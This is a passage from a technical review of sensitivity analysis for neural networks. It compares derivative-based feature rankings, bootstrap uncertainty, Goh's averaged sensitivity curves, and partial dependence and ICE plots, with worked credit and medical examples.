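| +1 on half the patterns, −1 on the rest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 on every pattern | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 20 on 1% of patterns, 0 on the rest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 | 1.99 |

The signed mean ranks the first feature last, although that feature affects every pattern more than the second feature does. Pizarroso and colleagues give a real example of opposite effects, from a network that predicts Madrid's daily electricity demand. Warmer weather raises demand in summer, when people use air conditioning, and lowers it in winter, when they use heating. The two effects partly cancel when averaged over a year, so the signed mean understates how much temperature matters.

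The second and third features tie on the mean absolute value, but the third has ten times the root mean square and a hundred times the maximum. A lender that wants to know what influences most of its decisions has little reason to rank the third feature higher, since it makes no difference to 99 percent of applicants. The root mean square or the maximum is more informative if the lender is concerned that a tiny difference might reverse its decision on an applicant. But the maximum depends on a single pattern, so one data-entry error can determine it. It also tends to increase with the number of patterns, which makes maxima from data sets of different sizes hard to compare.

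All of these rankings assume that the features are already in suitable units. Goh's overall index, part of the method in the next section, also starts from absolute changes. Variance-based indices, covered in a later section, divide up the variance of the output instead of averaging its slopes.

### Reading the mean and standard deviation together

The summaries are related by r² = m² + d². The root mean square therefore combines a feature's average effect with the variation around it, and reporting m and d separately shows how much each contributes. The NeuralSens package reports all three, and Pizarroso and colleagues interpret them as follows:

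- If the mean and standard deviation are both near zero, the feature has no effect.
- If only the standard deviation is near zero, the feature has a constant effect.
- If the standard deviation is well above zero, the effect changes from pattern to pattern, whatever the mean.

They demonstrated this on data from the formula X1² − 0.5·X2 plus a little noise. They also gave the network a third feature, X3, that had no effect. All three features followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the correct answers are known:

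| Feature | True slope | True mean and standard deviation | Network's mean | Network's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2·X1 | 0 and 2 | −0.005 | 1.945 |
| X2 | −0.5 | −0.5 and 0 | −0.486 | 0.067 |
| X3 | 0 | 0 and 0 | −0.003 | 0.030 |

X1 would seem as irrelevant as X3 from the mean alone, but its effect has the largest standard deviation of the three.

A large standard deviation in a feature's sensitivities may come from a nonlinear relationship between that feature and the output, or from the values of other features. Pizarroso and colleagues describe a changing effect as the first of these, which is not always right. If the output is x1 × x2, it is a straight-line function of x1 for any fixed x2, but its slope is x2, which differs between patterns. Plotting each sensitivity against the feature's value helps to separate the two causes. If the points lie close to a single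 curve, the feature's own value accounts for most of the variation.

In a classifier, converting scores to probabilities adds further variation. The income-and-savings network from the earlier sections has a score sensitivity to income of 4 everywhere, so the standard deviation is 0. Its probability sensitivity to income is 1.0 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0.181 at (1, 1), with a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.41. An analyst checking whether a feature has a constant effect should therefore use the score.

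There is also no agreed limit for "near zero". Pizarroso and colleagues say that setting one is difficult and that they are working on a statistical test. In their simulation, the standard deviations for X2 and X3 should have been exactly zero but were 0.03 to 0.07, so an imperfect fit alone can produce values of that size.

### Combining several output classes

A classifier with several classes gives a separate ranking for each. These rankings are often best left separate, because a feature may matter for only one class. Even then, the averages need careful interpretation. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network to identify three species of iris from the length and width of their petals and sepals. The mean sensitivity to petal length was −0.071 for setosa, −0.099 for versicolor and +0.205 for virginica. They concluded that a flower is more likely to be versicolor if its petals are shorter.

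But the standard deviation for versicolor was 0.176, well above the size of its mean, −0.099. Versicolor petals are longer than setosa petals and shorter than virginica petals, so shortening the petals should make versicolor more likely for a flower that resembles virginica and less likely for one that resembles setosa. The mean combines these opposite effects.

If the analyst needs one figure for the whole network, averaging the signed means over the classes does not work for probabilities. Because the probabilities add up to 1, their sensitivities to any feature add up to zero at every pattern. In the iris network, the average for petal length was only 0.012, although petal length had the largest root mean square of the four features. (The average was not exactly zero, so the outputs in that calculation evidently did not quite add up to 1.)

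The usual solution is to combine each class's root mean square, r_i. With K classes, three options are:

```
plain average:  (r_1 + … + r_K) / K
NeuralSens:     ( (√r_1 + … + √r_K) / K )²
Engelbrecht:    largest of r_1, …, r_K
```

These can disagree about whether a feature that matters greatly to one class should rank above a feature that matters a little to every class. For example, with three class scores:

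| Root mean squares for the three classes | Plain average | NeuralSens | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The NeuralSens formula favours features that affect all classes. Using the largest value across classes is safer for deciding which inputs to remove, because it avoids discarding a feature that matters for only one class.

### How certain is a ranking?

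An average over a sample of patterns depends on which patterns are in the sample. Its typical error, called the standard error, is d/√n. For the invented feature with a sensitivity of 20 on 1 percent of patterns, the standard error with 1,000 patterns is 1.99/√1000 = 0.063. Its mean absolute value could easily fall anywhere between 0.08 and 0.32, so whether it ranks above the feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 everywhere depends on chance. With only 100 patterns, there is a 37 percent chance that the sample contains none of the rare patterns, in which case the feature appears to have no effect.

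The bootstrap is a more general way to measure this uncertainty. Paass (1992), in *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm*, describes it as a way to obtain confidence intervals when no formula is available. For a ranking, it works as follows:

1. Draw n patterns at random from the data set's n patterns, allowing repeats.
2. Recompute every feature's summary from those patterns and rank the features.
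3. Repeat these two steps about 1,000 times.
4. Count how often one feature ranks above another.

If income ranks above savings in 990 of 1,000 repetitions, the order is fairly secure. If it does so in only 600, it is better to report the two as tied. The repetitions take little computing time because the sensitivities do not change.

Each repetition should use the same patterns for every feature. An earlier section listed the credit classifier's derivatives at five points from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Over these points, the mean sensitivity is 0.51 for income and 0.26 for savings. The ranges within two standard errors of these means are 0.24 to 0.79 and 0.12 to 0.39, which overlap. But income's sensitivity is exactly twice that of savings at each point, so income ranks first in every repetition that uses the same points for both features.

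The bootstrap is unreliable for the maximum because it understates the uncertainty. A repetition can never produce a larger maximum than the original sample's, and about 63 percent of repetitions include the most extreme pattern and so return the same maximum.

This procedure also treats the network as fixed, although different training data or starting weights would have produced a different network. To include that uncertainty, the analyst can train a new network on each resampled data set, which takes much more computation. *A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models* (Tibshirani, 1996) compared ways of estimating the uncertainty of a network's predictions. The bootstrap methods performed best, partly because they captured the variation due to starting weights. Including this variation is likely to be at least as important for sensitivities as for predictions, since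 a network can fit a function well and still get its slopes wrong.

Pizarroso and colleagues used their simulated formula to test whether retraining changes the summaries. They trained 50 networks at each of three sizes (1, 10 and 20 hidden units), all from different starting weights. The summaries hardly varied among networks with enough hidden units to predict well. However, the features in that simulation were unrelated. When features are correlated, networks with almost identical predictions can divide the effect differently among those features, so retraining is more likely to change their ranking.

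### Early applications

Saito and Nakano called the two measures in their 1988 diagnostic system "relation factors". The first is a symptom's effect on the disease output for a patient with no other symptoms, and the second is the average effect over all the patients in the data. Suppose 30 percent of patients have a fever, and a stiff neck raises the disease output by 0.6 for them but has no effect on the others. The first factor is then 0, and the second is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

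According to Corbett-Clark, the relation factors agreed with those doctors used. This suggests the network had learned familiar medical associations, but it does not show that the factors described the network completely. Saito and Nakano also extracted 443 if-then rules from a network trained on muscle-contraction headaches. A short list of relation factors is much easier to read, but it leaves out the combinations of symptoms that the rules contain.

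Guo and Uhrig's 1992 nuclear plant study used averaged derivatives to rank the variables that influence the heat rate, whose frequent changes could waste energy. According to Baron, one network first grouped similar operating records into clusters, and a second learned to predict the heat rate from the cluster centres. The derivatives came from the second network.

Clustering reduces the amount of data, but it can change what an average represents. If each cluster centre counts once, an operating condition that lasts for an hour a year gets as much weight as one that lasts for months. An engineer who wants to know which variables affect the yearly energy loss would need to weight each centre by the number of records in its cluster.

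The most serious problem with averages appeared in a network for diagnosing heart attacks. In tests on 331 emergency patients, William Baxt found that the network recognised 97.2 percent of the heart attacks and correctly ruled out a heart attack in 96.2 percent of the other patients. The physicians treating the same patients achieved 77.7 and 84.7 percent. To find out how the network made its diagnoses, Baxt changed one clinical variable at a time in each patient's data and plotted a histogram of the changes in the output. For some variables, the histogram had two peaks.

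Averaging a feature's effects can hide differences between groups of patients. If an abnormal test result raises the network's output by 0.5 for 40 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, the mean effect is 0.2, which is wrong for every patient. The standard deviation of 0.24 shows that the effect varies, but not that the patients fall into two groups, which a histogram would show.

Baxt (1994), in *A Neural Network Trained to Identify the Presence of Myocardial Infarction*, then compared the patients in the two peaks. The same finding had a different effect in each group because the patients' other data differed. Some of these relationships between findings contradicted accepted knowledge about the signs of a heart attack. Baxt suggested that the network might be so accurate because it used relationships that doctors did not know about.

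That is possible, but the network can be accurate overall even if some of its unusual relationships are not real. It might owe most of its accuracy to familiar signs, and some of the unusual relationships could be accidents of the training data. *Bootstrapping Confidence Intervals for Clinical Input Variable Effects in a Network* (Baxt and White, 1995) applied the bootstrap to the effects of the network's inputs, a way to check whether such effects could be due to chance.

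### Predicting credit-card defaults

Horel and colleagues used the root mean square to rank the features of a network that predicts whether credit-card customers will default. They trained it on 25,000 customers and tested it on another 5,000. To make the importances add up to 100, they divided each feature's root mean square by the total for all 23 features and multiplied by 100.

These percentages are not comparable with those for a single customer, which use squared derivatives without taking the root. In the income-and-savings network, the score's derivatives are 4 for income and 2 for savings for every customer, yet the single-customer formula gives 80 and 20 percent, while the formula for the whole data set gives 67 and 33 percent.

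The five most important features in the credit-card network were, in order, the latest repayment status, the latest payment amount, the credit limit, the previous month's payment amount, and the repayment status two months earlier. Horel and colleagues compared this ranking with one from LIME. Since LIME explains one customer at a time, they counted how often it selected each feature. Four of LIME's top five features were the same, with the customer's age replacing the older repayment status. A decision tree and a logistic regression trained on the same data also gave similar rankings, so the main features are less likely to be peculiar to one network or method.

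Next, they kept only the features that together accounted for 90 percent of the total importance, about 10 of the 23. They trained a smaller network on these features and compared it with the original, training each network 30 times. The average error on the test customers was 18.66 percent with all the features and 18.47 percent with the selected ones.

The difference of 0.19 percentage points amounts to about 10 of the 5,000 test customers, too few to conclude that removing features improved the predictions. The smaller network also had half as many hidden units and no penalty on large weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing features. About 22 percent of the customers in this data set defaulted, so always predicting "no default" would be wrong about 22 percent of the time. Even the full set of features improves on that by less than 4 points, which limits how much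 harm removing some of them could do. The result still supports using fewer features, but a stronger test of the ranking would compare the selected features with 10 chosen at random.

### Removing inputs

Engelbrecht developed a systematic procedure for pruning, the removal of inputs. It trains the network until the error on separate validation data begins to rise. For each input, it then computes the root mean square sensitivity of each output over the patterns and keeps the largest value. It sorts the inputs by this value from highest to lowest and looks for a large gap. In the experiments, a gap was large enough if an input's value was less than half that of the input above it. The procedure removes every input below the gap, retrains the network, and repeats.

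One test used an artificial time series with ten inputs, only three of which affected the output. The three relevant inputs had values between 0.59 and 1.12, and the seven irrelevant inputs between 0.07 and 0.23. Since 0.23 is less than half of 0.59, the rule correctly identified the seven inputs to remove. Real data may not have such a clear gap, and Engelbrecht acknowledged that the best threshold depends on the problem.

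To avoid choosing a threshold for the gap, Engelbrecht developed a second rule, which removes an input if the variance of its sensitivities is not significantly above a value near zero. The rule uses the variance instead of the mean because positive and negative sensitivities can cancel in the mean. But an input with a sensitivity of 0.5 at every pattern has a variance of zero, so the rule would remove it, whereas NeuralSens would correctly report a constant effect. The root mean square avoids both the cancellation and the removal of inputs with a constant effect.

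The flaw is less serious in a classifier that outputs probabilities, because the slope of the final sigmoid varies between patterns, so a useful input rarely has constant sensitivity. Engelbrecht's procedure also checks accuracy after each round of pruning and restores the previous network if accuracy has fallen too far. On the iris data, the variance rule removed both sepal measurements and left test accuracy at 97.7 percent. On breast cancer data, it reduced nine inputs to three, and test accuracy fell only from 98.1 to 97.8 percent. The removed inputs may still have contained relevant information, because a retrained network can use a correlated input instead.

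## Goh's averaged sensitivity curves

Tiong Hwee Goh, of the National University of Singapore, published a method that averages a network's response separately at each value of a feature and plots the averages as a curve. The curve shows where along the feature's range the network responds to it, which a single number per feature cannot do. Suppose a lender's network reacts strongly to differences in income between $60,000 and $70,000 but ignores differences below and above that range. An average over all applicants would hide this threshold, which is probably the most useful thing to know about how the network treats income.

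Goh's *Semantic extraction using neural network modelling and sensitivity analysis* (1993) assumes that the analyst has only historical records of a system's inputs and outputs, such as a lender's past applications and decisions. Goh trained a network on the records and analysed the network in place of the system. In 1996 Goh and Francis Wong issued a technical report with the same title, and Corbett-Clark recorded the report's central formula in the 1998 thesis.

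### The Point Sensitivity Index

Goh and Wong called their measure the Point Sensitivity Index, or PSI. For feature i at the value x, it is

```
PSI_i(x) = sum over patterns n of
           | f(pattern n with feature i set to x) − f(pattern n with feature i set to x + δ) |
```

where f is the network's output and δ is a small step. All the other features keep the values they have in pattern n. Dividing the sum by the number of patterns gives an average, which makes data sets of different sizes comparable. The heights given below are all averages.

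To draw the curve for one feature:

1. Choose a step δ and a list of values that covers the feature's range.
2. Set the feature to the first value in every pattern and run the network on each altered pattern.
3. Add δ to the feature in every pattern and run the network again.
4. For each pattern, take the difference between the two outputs and drop its sign.
5. Average the differences and plot the result above the first value.
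6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other values on the list.

Take the first credit classifier, which approves when 4·income + 2·savings − 3 is above zero. An applicant with savings s therefore needs an income above 0.75 − s/2. Four applicants have the following thresholds:

| Savings | Income needed for approval |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.675 |
| 0.35 | 0.575 |
| 0.55 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 |

Let f be the predicted class, with refusal coded as 0 and approval as 1, and let δ be 0.1. At an income of 0.6, the step to 0.7 changes the decision only for the applicant with savings of 0.15, so the average is 0.25. The steps from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 also change one decision each, so the curve for income is 0.25 at these four incomes and zero elsewhere. The applicants' actual incomes do not affect the curve, because the procedure overwrites them.

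Goh's method starts from each real applicant and changes one feature alone, sweeping it through every value, including values that are rare in the data. The other features keep that applicant's actual values, so their combinations are ones that really occurred. A Lek profile makes the same sweep but holds the other features at a few fixed settings.

### What the curves cost

For K values, N patterns and P features, the procedure takes 2 × K × N × P runs of the network. Spacing the values exactly δ apart nearly halves this number, because the output at x + δ is also the starting output for the next value, so each pattern needs only K + 1 runs per feature.

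For a data set like the one Horel and colleagues used, with 25,000 credit-card customers and 23 features, testing 100 values per feature would take 115 million runs the first way and 58 million the second. Computing every derivative at the customers' actual patterns takes only 25,000 backward passes. Using a random sample of 1,000 customers reduces the second total to 2.3 million runs, which is manageable for a small network.

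Sampling makes the curve noisier. When f is the predicted class, the curve's height is the proportion p of patterns whose class changes, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), where N is the number of patterns sampled. For a true height of 0.05, the standard error is 0.007 with 1,000 patterns and 0.022 with 100.

### Why boundaries appear as peaks and plateaus

When f is the predicted class, a pattern adds 1 to the sum if its class changes between x and x + δ, and 0 otherwise. As long as no pattern changes class twice within one step, the averaged curve is a histogram of the feature values at which patterns change class.

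Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and consider the curve for x1 under three rules.

For the rule **"x1 exceeds 0.5"**, every pattern crosses the boundary at x1 = 0.5, whatever its x2 value, so the curve is zero except for a spike of height 1 there. The spike is δ wide, because any step that starts less than δ below 0.5 crosses the boundary.

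For the rule "x1 + x2 exceeds 1", a pattern crosses the boundary where x1 equals 1 − x2. Since x2 is uniform, the crossings are spread evenly. Each step of length δ contains a fraction δ of them, so the curve is flat at height δ.

Under the rule **"x1 and x2 both exceed 0.5,"** patterns with x2 above 0.5 cross the decision boundary at x1 = 0.5. The others never cross it, because they fail the rule whatever x1 is. The spike is still at x1 = 0.5, but its height is only 0.5.

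With a step of δ = 0.05, the first curve has a spike of height 1 and the second is flat at 0.05, although every pattern crosses the boundary once in both cases. The areas under these two curves are equal (1 × δ and δ × 1), apart from a small loss at the top of the range, where a step would take x1 above 1. The area under the third curve is half as large because only half the patterns cross.

Engelbrecht, who later replaced Goh's differences with exact derivatives, called a boundary "axis-parallel" if it lies at a fixed value of one feature and "non-axis-parallel" if it also depends on other features. An axis-parallel boundary produces a peak in the sensitivity curve, while a non-axis-parallel boundary produces similar sensitivities over a range of values.

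A trained network's probability changes gradually between 0 and 1, so the peaks in its sensitivity curves are rounded. Suppose the network has learned the first rule as sigmoid(40·(x1 − 0.5)). A step of 0.05 centred on the boundary changes this probability by 0.46. With the more gradual sigmoid(10·(x1 − 0.5)), the same step changes it by only 0.12. Both networks put the boundary in the same place, and the areas under their curves are almost equal. The height of a peak therefore depends partly on how steeply the probability changes at the boundary, and a feature that decides every case can have a low, broad peak.

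The class score would not reveal the boundary. In both networks it is a linear function of x1, so its sensitivity curve is flat. Saturation makes the boundary visible in the probability's curve, although it also made the probability a poor guide to the evidence behind a confident decision.

### Locating class boundaries in a credit system

Goh used the method in three ways. The first was to find a system's decision boundaries. The test cases included a simple credit rating system.

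The income-and-savings classifier shows what such curves can look like. Suppose that income and savings are independent and uniform among the applicants. The entries below are the heights of the averaged curves divided by δ, for a very small step:

| Value of the feature | Income, using the class | Income, using the probability | Savings, using the class | Savings, using the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
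| 0.1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.36 |

When the output is the class, the income curve is a plateau from 0.25 to 0.75. Applicants with an income below 0.25 are refused and those with an income above 0.75 are approved, whatever their savings. Between these values, the decision depends on both features. The savings curve is a lower plateau across the whole range, so no savings value determines the decision by itself.

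The income curve for the probability is a wide hump with no clear edges. This network's probability changes slowly, so a large part of the change occurs well away from the boundary. A network trained on a lender's consistent past decisions would usually have a steeper output, and its two curves would be more alike.

A plateau shows the range of incomes the boundary spans, but not the boundary's equation. Some of the many boundaries that span incomes from 0.25 to 0.75 would give the same curve, so the analyst has to look at income and savings together to find the equation.

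### Finding the inputs with the largest effect

Goh's second use was to determine which inputs have the largest effect on the output, which the 1993 abstract calls causal inference. This requires reducing each curve to one number. Corbett-Clark gives a formula only for the curve, so the following overall index is a reconstruction:

```
overall effect of feature i = sum of the averaged PSI_i over values spaced δ apart,
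                              from the bottom of the range to the top
```

For one pattern, this sum is the total amount the output rises and falls as the feature moves through its range. If f is the predicted class, the sum is the number of times the class changes. The index is the average of these sums over the patterns.

For the credit classifier, it gives income 1 and savings 0.5 when f is the class, because a change in income can alter the decision for every applicant, while a change in savings can alter it for only half of them. When f is the probability, the figures are 0.74 and 0.37, which is the same two-to-one ratio.

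This index differs from the mean absolute sensitivity of the previous section, which uses only the values that the feature takes in the data. If nearly all applicants have incomes above 0.75, the decision hardly depends on small differences in their incomes, and the mean absolute sensitivity of the class probability will be low. The overall index may still be high because it also counts low incomes, which few of these applicants have. An analyst who wants to know what affects current customers should weight each value of the feature by how often it occurs.

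Goh also tested the index "under different input conditions" by computing it on subsets of the data. The third rule, in which both features must exceed 0.5, shows the benefit:

| Patterns included | Height of the x1 curve at 0.5 |
|---|---|
| All | 0.5 |
| Only those with x2 above 0.5 | 1 |
| Only those with x2 at or below 0.5 | 0 |

The overall figure of 0.5 is wrong for every individual pattern, much as the average effects in Baxt's heart-attack network were. When the data are split by the value of x2, x1 determines the output for half of the patterns and has no effect on the rest.

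One of Goh's test problems, the decoder, has this structure. In digital electronics, a decoder reads several binary inputs and switches on a different output line for each combination. With two inputs, the line for "1 and 1" responds to the first input only when the second is 1. With four inputs, each line responds to a given input only when the other three have the right values, which happens in one of their eight combinations. The average effect of every input is therefore 1/8, although in that one combination the input controls the line completely. Because the inputs are binary, δ has to be a full step from 0 to 1. Goh also tested parity, whose output depends on whether the number of inputs equal to 1 is odd or even.

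Subset analysis works well if the analyst divides the data in the right place. If we divide the patterns for the third rule at x2 = 0.3 instead of 0.5, the peak is 0 in the lower group and 0.71 in the upper one, because the upper group still includes some patterns that cannot cross. With 20 features, each has 19 possible partners, so dividing each partner once into high and low values produces 760 curves. Many of these will differ a little by chance, particularly when the subsets are small. It is safer to test a few divisions chosen for a prior reason, or to confirm a difference on data that was not used to find it.

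*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review of explanation methods for clinical research, also recommends drawing averaged curves separately for different values of a second feature to check whether the two features interact.

### Detecting exceptional cases

The third use was to search historical data for exceptions or special input cases. This procedure is again a reconstruction from the formula. Since the curve is a histogram of boundary crossings, a small group of patterns that the network treats differently should produce a small peak away from the main one. The analyst can save the individual differences from step 4 before averaging them, then look up which patterns produced the small peak.

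Suppose a lender normally approves applicants with an income above 0.5, but accepts an income of only 0.2 from the 5 percent with the highest savings. With 1,000 applicants, the income curve has a peak of 0.95 at 0.5 and another of 0.05 at 0.2. Anyone who checked the records of the 50 applicants behind the second peak would find that they all have very high savings. The lender's staff may have applied this policy without writing it down.

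This works only for exceptions that the network has learned. If the records contain one approval that broke the rules, a well-trained network will probably not learn it, and the curve will have no peak there. Such a case is easier to find by listing the records where the network's prediction disagrees with the recorded decision. A network that has memorised the odd approval would show a peak, but memorising a data-entry error can also create one. A small peak is a reason to check the records behind it, which will usually settle whether the exception is real.

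### Comparison with partial dependence

The most widely used curve of this type today is the partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, give its formula, which in the notation used above is:

```
partial dependence of f on feature i at x = average over patterns n of

f(pattern n with feature i set to x)
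```

Partial dependence uses the same altered patterns as Goh's curve, so an analyst can draw both from one set of runs. Partial dependence averages the outputs, so its change from x to x + δ is the average of the signed changes, while Goh's curve averages their absolute values. The averaged PSI is therefore at least as large as the magnitude of the change in partial dependence, and the two are equal when no two patterns' outputs move in opposite directions.

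They are equal for the three rules above because raising x1 can only change a refusal into an approval. The partial dependence curve jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5 for the first rule, rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 for the second, and jumps from 0 to 0.5 for the third. These curves contain all the information in Goh's curves and also show that the effect is positive.

The two differ when a feature has opposite effects on different patterns. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 examples from the formula

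0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·(1 if X3 ≥ 0, otherwise 0)

plus random noise, with all three features uniform between −1 and 1. The slope with respect to X2 is +5 for half of the examples and −5 for the other half. They fitted a model based on decision trees and found that its partial dependence on X2 was almost flat, which wrongly suggests that X2 hardly matters. For the formula itself, the averaged PSI would be 5δ at every value of X2.

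However, a feature with a slope of +5 for every pattern would also have an averaged PSI of 5δ. Goh's curve shows that X2 matters but gives no hint that it raises some outputs and lowers others. A simple modification is to average the increases and the decreases separately:

```
averaged PSI                  = average increase + average decrease
change in partial dependence  = average increase − average decrease
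```

Both averages are 2.5δ for X2, while they are 5δ and 0 for the feature with the constant slope. Plotting the two averages as separate curves takes no extra runs and shows the direction of the change, which the absolute value removes.

The loss of direction can matter even when all patterns agree. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* plots a model's predicted risk against the slope of the ST segment, part of the heart's electrical trace. Doctors code this slope as 1 for rising, 2 for flat and 3 for falling. The average risk is low at 1, higher at 2 and slightly lower at 3. A PSI curve would have a large value for the step from 1 to 2 and a smaller one for the step from 2 to 3, but it would not show that the risk rises in the first step and falls in the second.

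### Keeping the individual curves

Goldstein and colleagues' solution was to draw a separate curve for each pattern instead of averaging. Each curve in their individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots shows the output for one pattern as the chosen feature moves through its range. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. Neural network researchers had already tried something similar. Corbett-Clark describes a 1998 method by Tony Plate and three co-authors that extended Baxt's one-variable-at-a-time changes to continuous features, and Goldstein and colleagues name Plate's later work as the closest to their own.

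They also plot the slopes of the individual curves, and this derivative plot is the modern method most similar to the PSI. It shows one slope per pattern at each value of the feature. The signed mean of these slopes is the slope of the partial dependence curve, and for a small step their mean absolute value is the averaged PSI divided by δ. Goldstein and colleagues add a third curve, the standard deviation of the slopes. The previous section applied the same summaries to whole data sets, but here they are computed separately at each value of one feature.

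In an example with Boston house prices, the partial dependence on the average age of homes was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight fall. The slopes were close to zero for all districts up to an age of about 60. Beyond that, some were positive and others negative, and their standard deviation rose. When Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by the number of rooms, greater age tended to go with higher predicted prices where homes had more rooms than the median, and with lower prices where they had fewer. A PSI curve would also have risen above an age of 60, but explaining the rise would have required dividing the data by the number of rooms.

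Thousands of individual curves are hard to rank by eye, and a recent engineering paper again reduces them to one number per feature. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, compute the standard deviation of the output along each ICE curve and average these standard deviations over the patterns. They propose this as a replacement for the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve, in which opposite effects cancel. Like Goh, they measure the size of each pattern's response before averaging. For the three rules, the possible indices for x1 are:

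| Rule | Overall index from the PSI | Palar and colleagues' index | Standard deviation of partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 exceeds 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 exceeds 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Both exceed 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The index from the PSI is the same for the first two rules because every pattern changes class once. Palar and colleagues' index is lower for the second rule because some patterns change class near one end of the range and so have the same class almost throughout. Their index reflects how evenly the feature's range is divided between the classes, while the PSI counts only the changes. Neither is better in general, but the PSI's count is more sensitive to ripples. An output that rises and falls by 0.01 a hundred times changes by a total of 2, compared with 1 for an output that rises steadily from 0 to 1.

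### Choosing the step

The step δ affects spikes and plateaus differently. When f is the predicted class, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.01 leaves the spike for "x1 exceeds 0.5" at height 1 but lowers the plateau for "x1 + x2 exceeds 1" from 0.05 to 0.01. On a shared plot, the second feature may then look irrelevant. Dividing by δ keeps the plateau at 1 but raises the spike from 20 to 100. The areas under the divided curves hardly change, so they are more reliable for comparing features.

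If the step δ is smaller than the spacing between the chosen values, the curve can miss a class boundary. Suppose we evaluate the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on with a step of 0.01, and the class changes at 0.55. We then compare 0.50 with 0.51 and 0.60 with 0.61. The class is the same within each pair, so the curve is zero everywhere. Spacing the values exactly δ apart avoids this problem and takes fewer runs.

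A large step can miss a narrow band. If the network approves only incomes between 0.51 and 0.54, it refuses at both ends of a step from 0.50 to 0.55. Repeating the calculation with half the step takes little computation and can reveal such bands. When the features have different units, it also makes sense to set δ to the same fraction of each feature's range.

### Sweeping through inputs that do not exist

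With 100 values per feature, about 99 of every 100 runs replace the pattern's actual value for that feature with a different one. If the features are related, many of these altered patterns will be unlike any in the data. Partial dependence and ICE plots have the same problem. Palar and colleagues assume that all inputs are independent, which is reasonable for engineers who can set each design variable freely. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* advises against partial dependence when features are highly correlated.

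The curve for income uses the applicants' savings but ignores which income went with which savings. It would be exactly the same if the lender's data contained no relationship between the two. To see the consequence, recall the four networks that agree on every applicant whose income equals their savings. If both features are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the averaged curves for the predicted class are:

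| Score | Curve for income | Curve for savings |
|---|---|---|
| 4·income + 2·savings − 3 | 2δ from 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5δ throughout |
| 6·income − 3 | Spike of 1 at 0.5 | 0 |
| 6·savings − 3 | 0 | Spike of 1 at 0.5 |
| 10·income − 4·savings − 3 | 2.5δ from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4δ throughout |

Each of these curves correctly describes its own network, but Goh wanted to learn about the system that produced the records. An analyst who trained only one of these networks might report a sharp income threshold that the lender never used.

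Goldstein and colleagues mark each pattern's actual value with a dot on its ICE curve to show which parts of the plot lie far from the data. The PSI can also use the restriction from accumulated local effects, including a pattern in the average at x only if its own value is close to x. This reduces the method's coverage, because values that are rare in the data then have few patterns to average.

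### From peaks to rules

Corbett-Clark reports that Goh and Wong wrote rules from the peaks, though only loosely, and demonstrated the approach on artificial data sets. With artificial data, the analyst can know the right answer. Such data may also be free of the correlations and uneven distributions that make real curves hard to read.

An uneven distribution of patterns can turn a plateau into a peak. Suppose the rule is again "x1 + x2 exceeds 1", but 60 percent of patterns have x2 between 0.25 and 0.30. These patterns all cross the boundary when x1 is between 0.70 and 0.75. With a step of 0.05, the curve for x1 reaches at least 0.6 at 0.70, and a reader might conclude that the rule is "x1 exceeds 0.7". Plotting the curve separately for subsets of the patterns can reveal the mistake, because patterns with x2 above 0.5 all cross at values of x1 below 0.5. A peak that moves between subsets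 suggests a slanted boundary. If the peak changes only in height, that suggests a fixed threshold that applies under some condition.

Chance can also produce peaks. If the plateau's true height is 0.05 and there are only 100 patterns, each step contains five crossings on average, but the count varies. Over 20 steps, the curve typically ranges from about 0.01 to about 0.09, and the highest points may look like thresholds.

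Even genuine peaks do not determine the form of the rule. The rules "both x1 and x2 exceed 0.5" and "x1 or x2 exceeds 0.5" produce identical curves, with a peak of height 0.5 at the value 0.5 for each feature, but classify half of all patterns differently. The peaks match because x1 decides the outcome only when x2 is above 0.5 under the first rule, and only when x2 is at or below 0.5 under the second. Computing the curve for x1 only on patterns with x2 above 0.5 distinguishes the rules, since its peak is then 1 under the first and it is flat at 0 under the second.

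Corbett-Clark criticised many rule-extraction methods because they do not guarantee any fixed relationship between the rules and the network. Rules read from peaks have the same weakness, but an analyst can easily measure how serious it is by applying a rule to held-out patterns and counting how often it gives the same class as the network. For example, the false rule "x1 exceeds 0.7" would reject a pattern with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.6, which the network accepts.

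## Locating class boundaries with exact derivatives

Goh's curves locate a boundary by varying a feature across its whole range for every pattern. In 1999 Engelbrecht described a method that uses the training patterns unchanged. The analyst computes the exact derivative of the output with respect to the feature at each pattern and plots its size, without averaging, against the pattern's own value for that feature. Patterns near a class boundary appear as high points on the plot.

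### Why the dots are highest at a boundary

The derivative of a sigmoid output o is the derivative of its score times the slope o(1 − o), which is largest at the class boundary, where o is 0.5. So if the score changes at a steady rate, the dots rise to a peak at the boundary.

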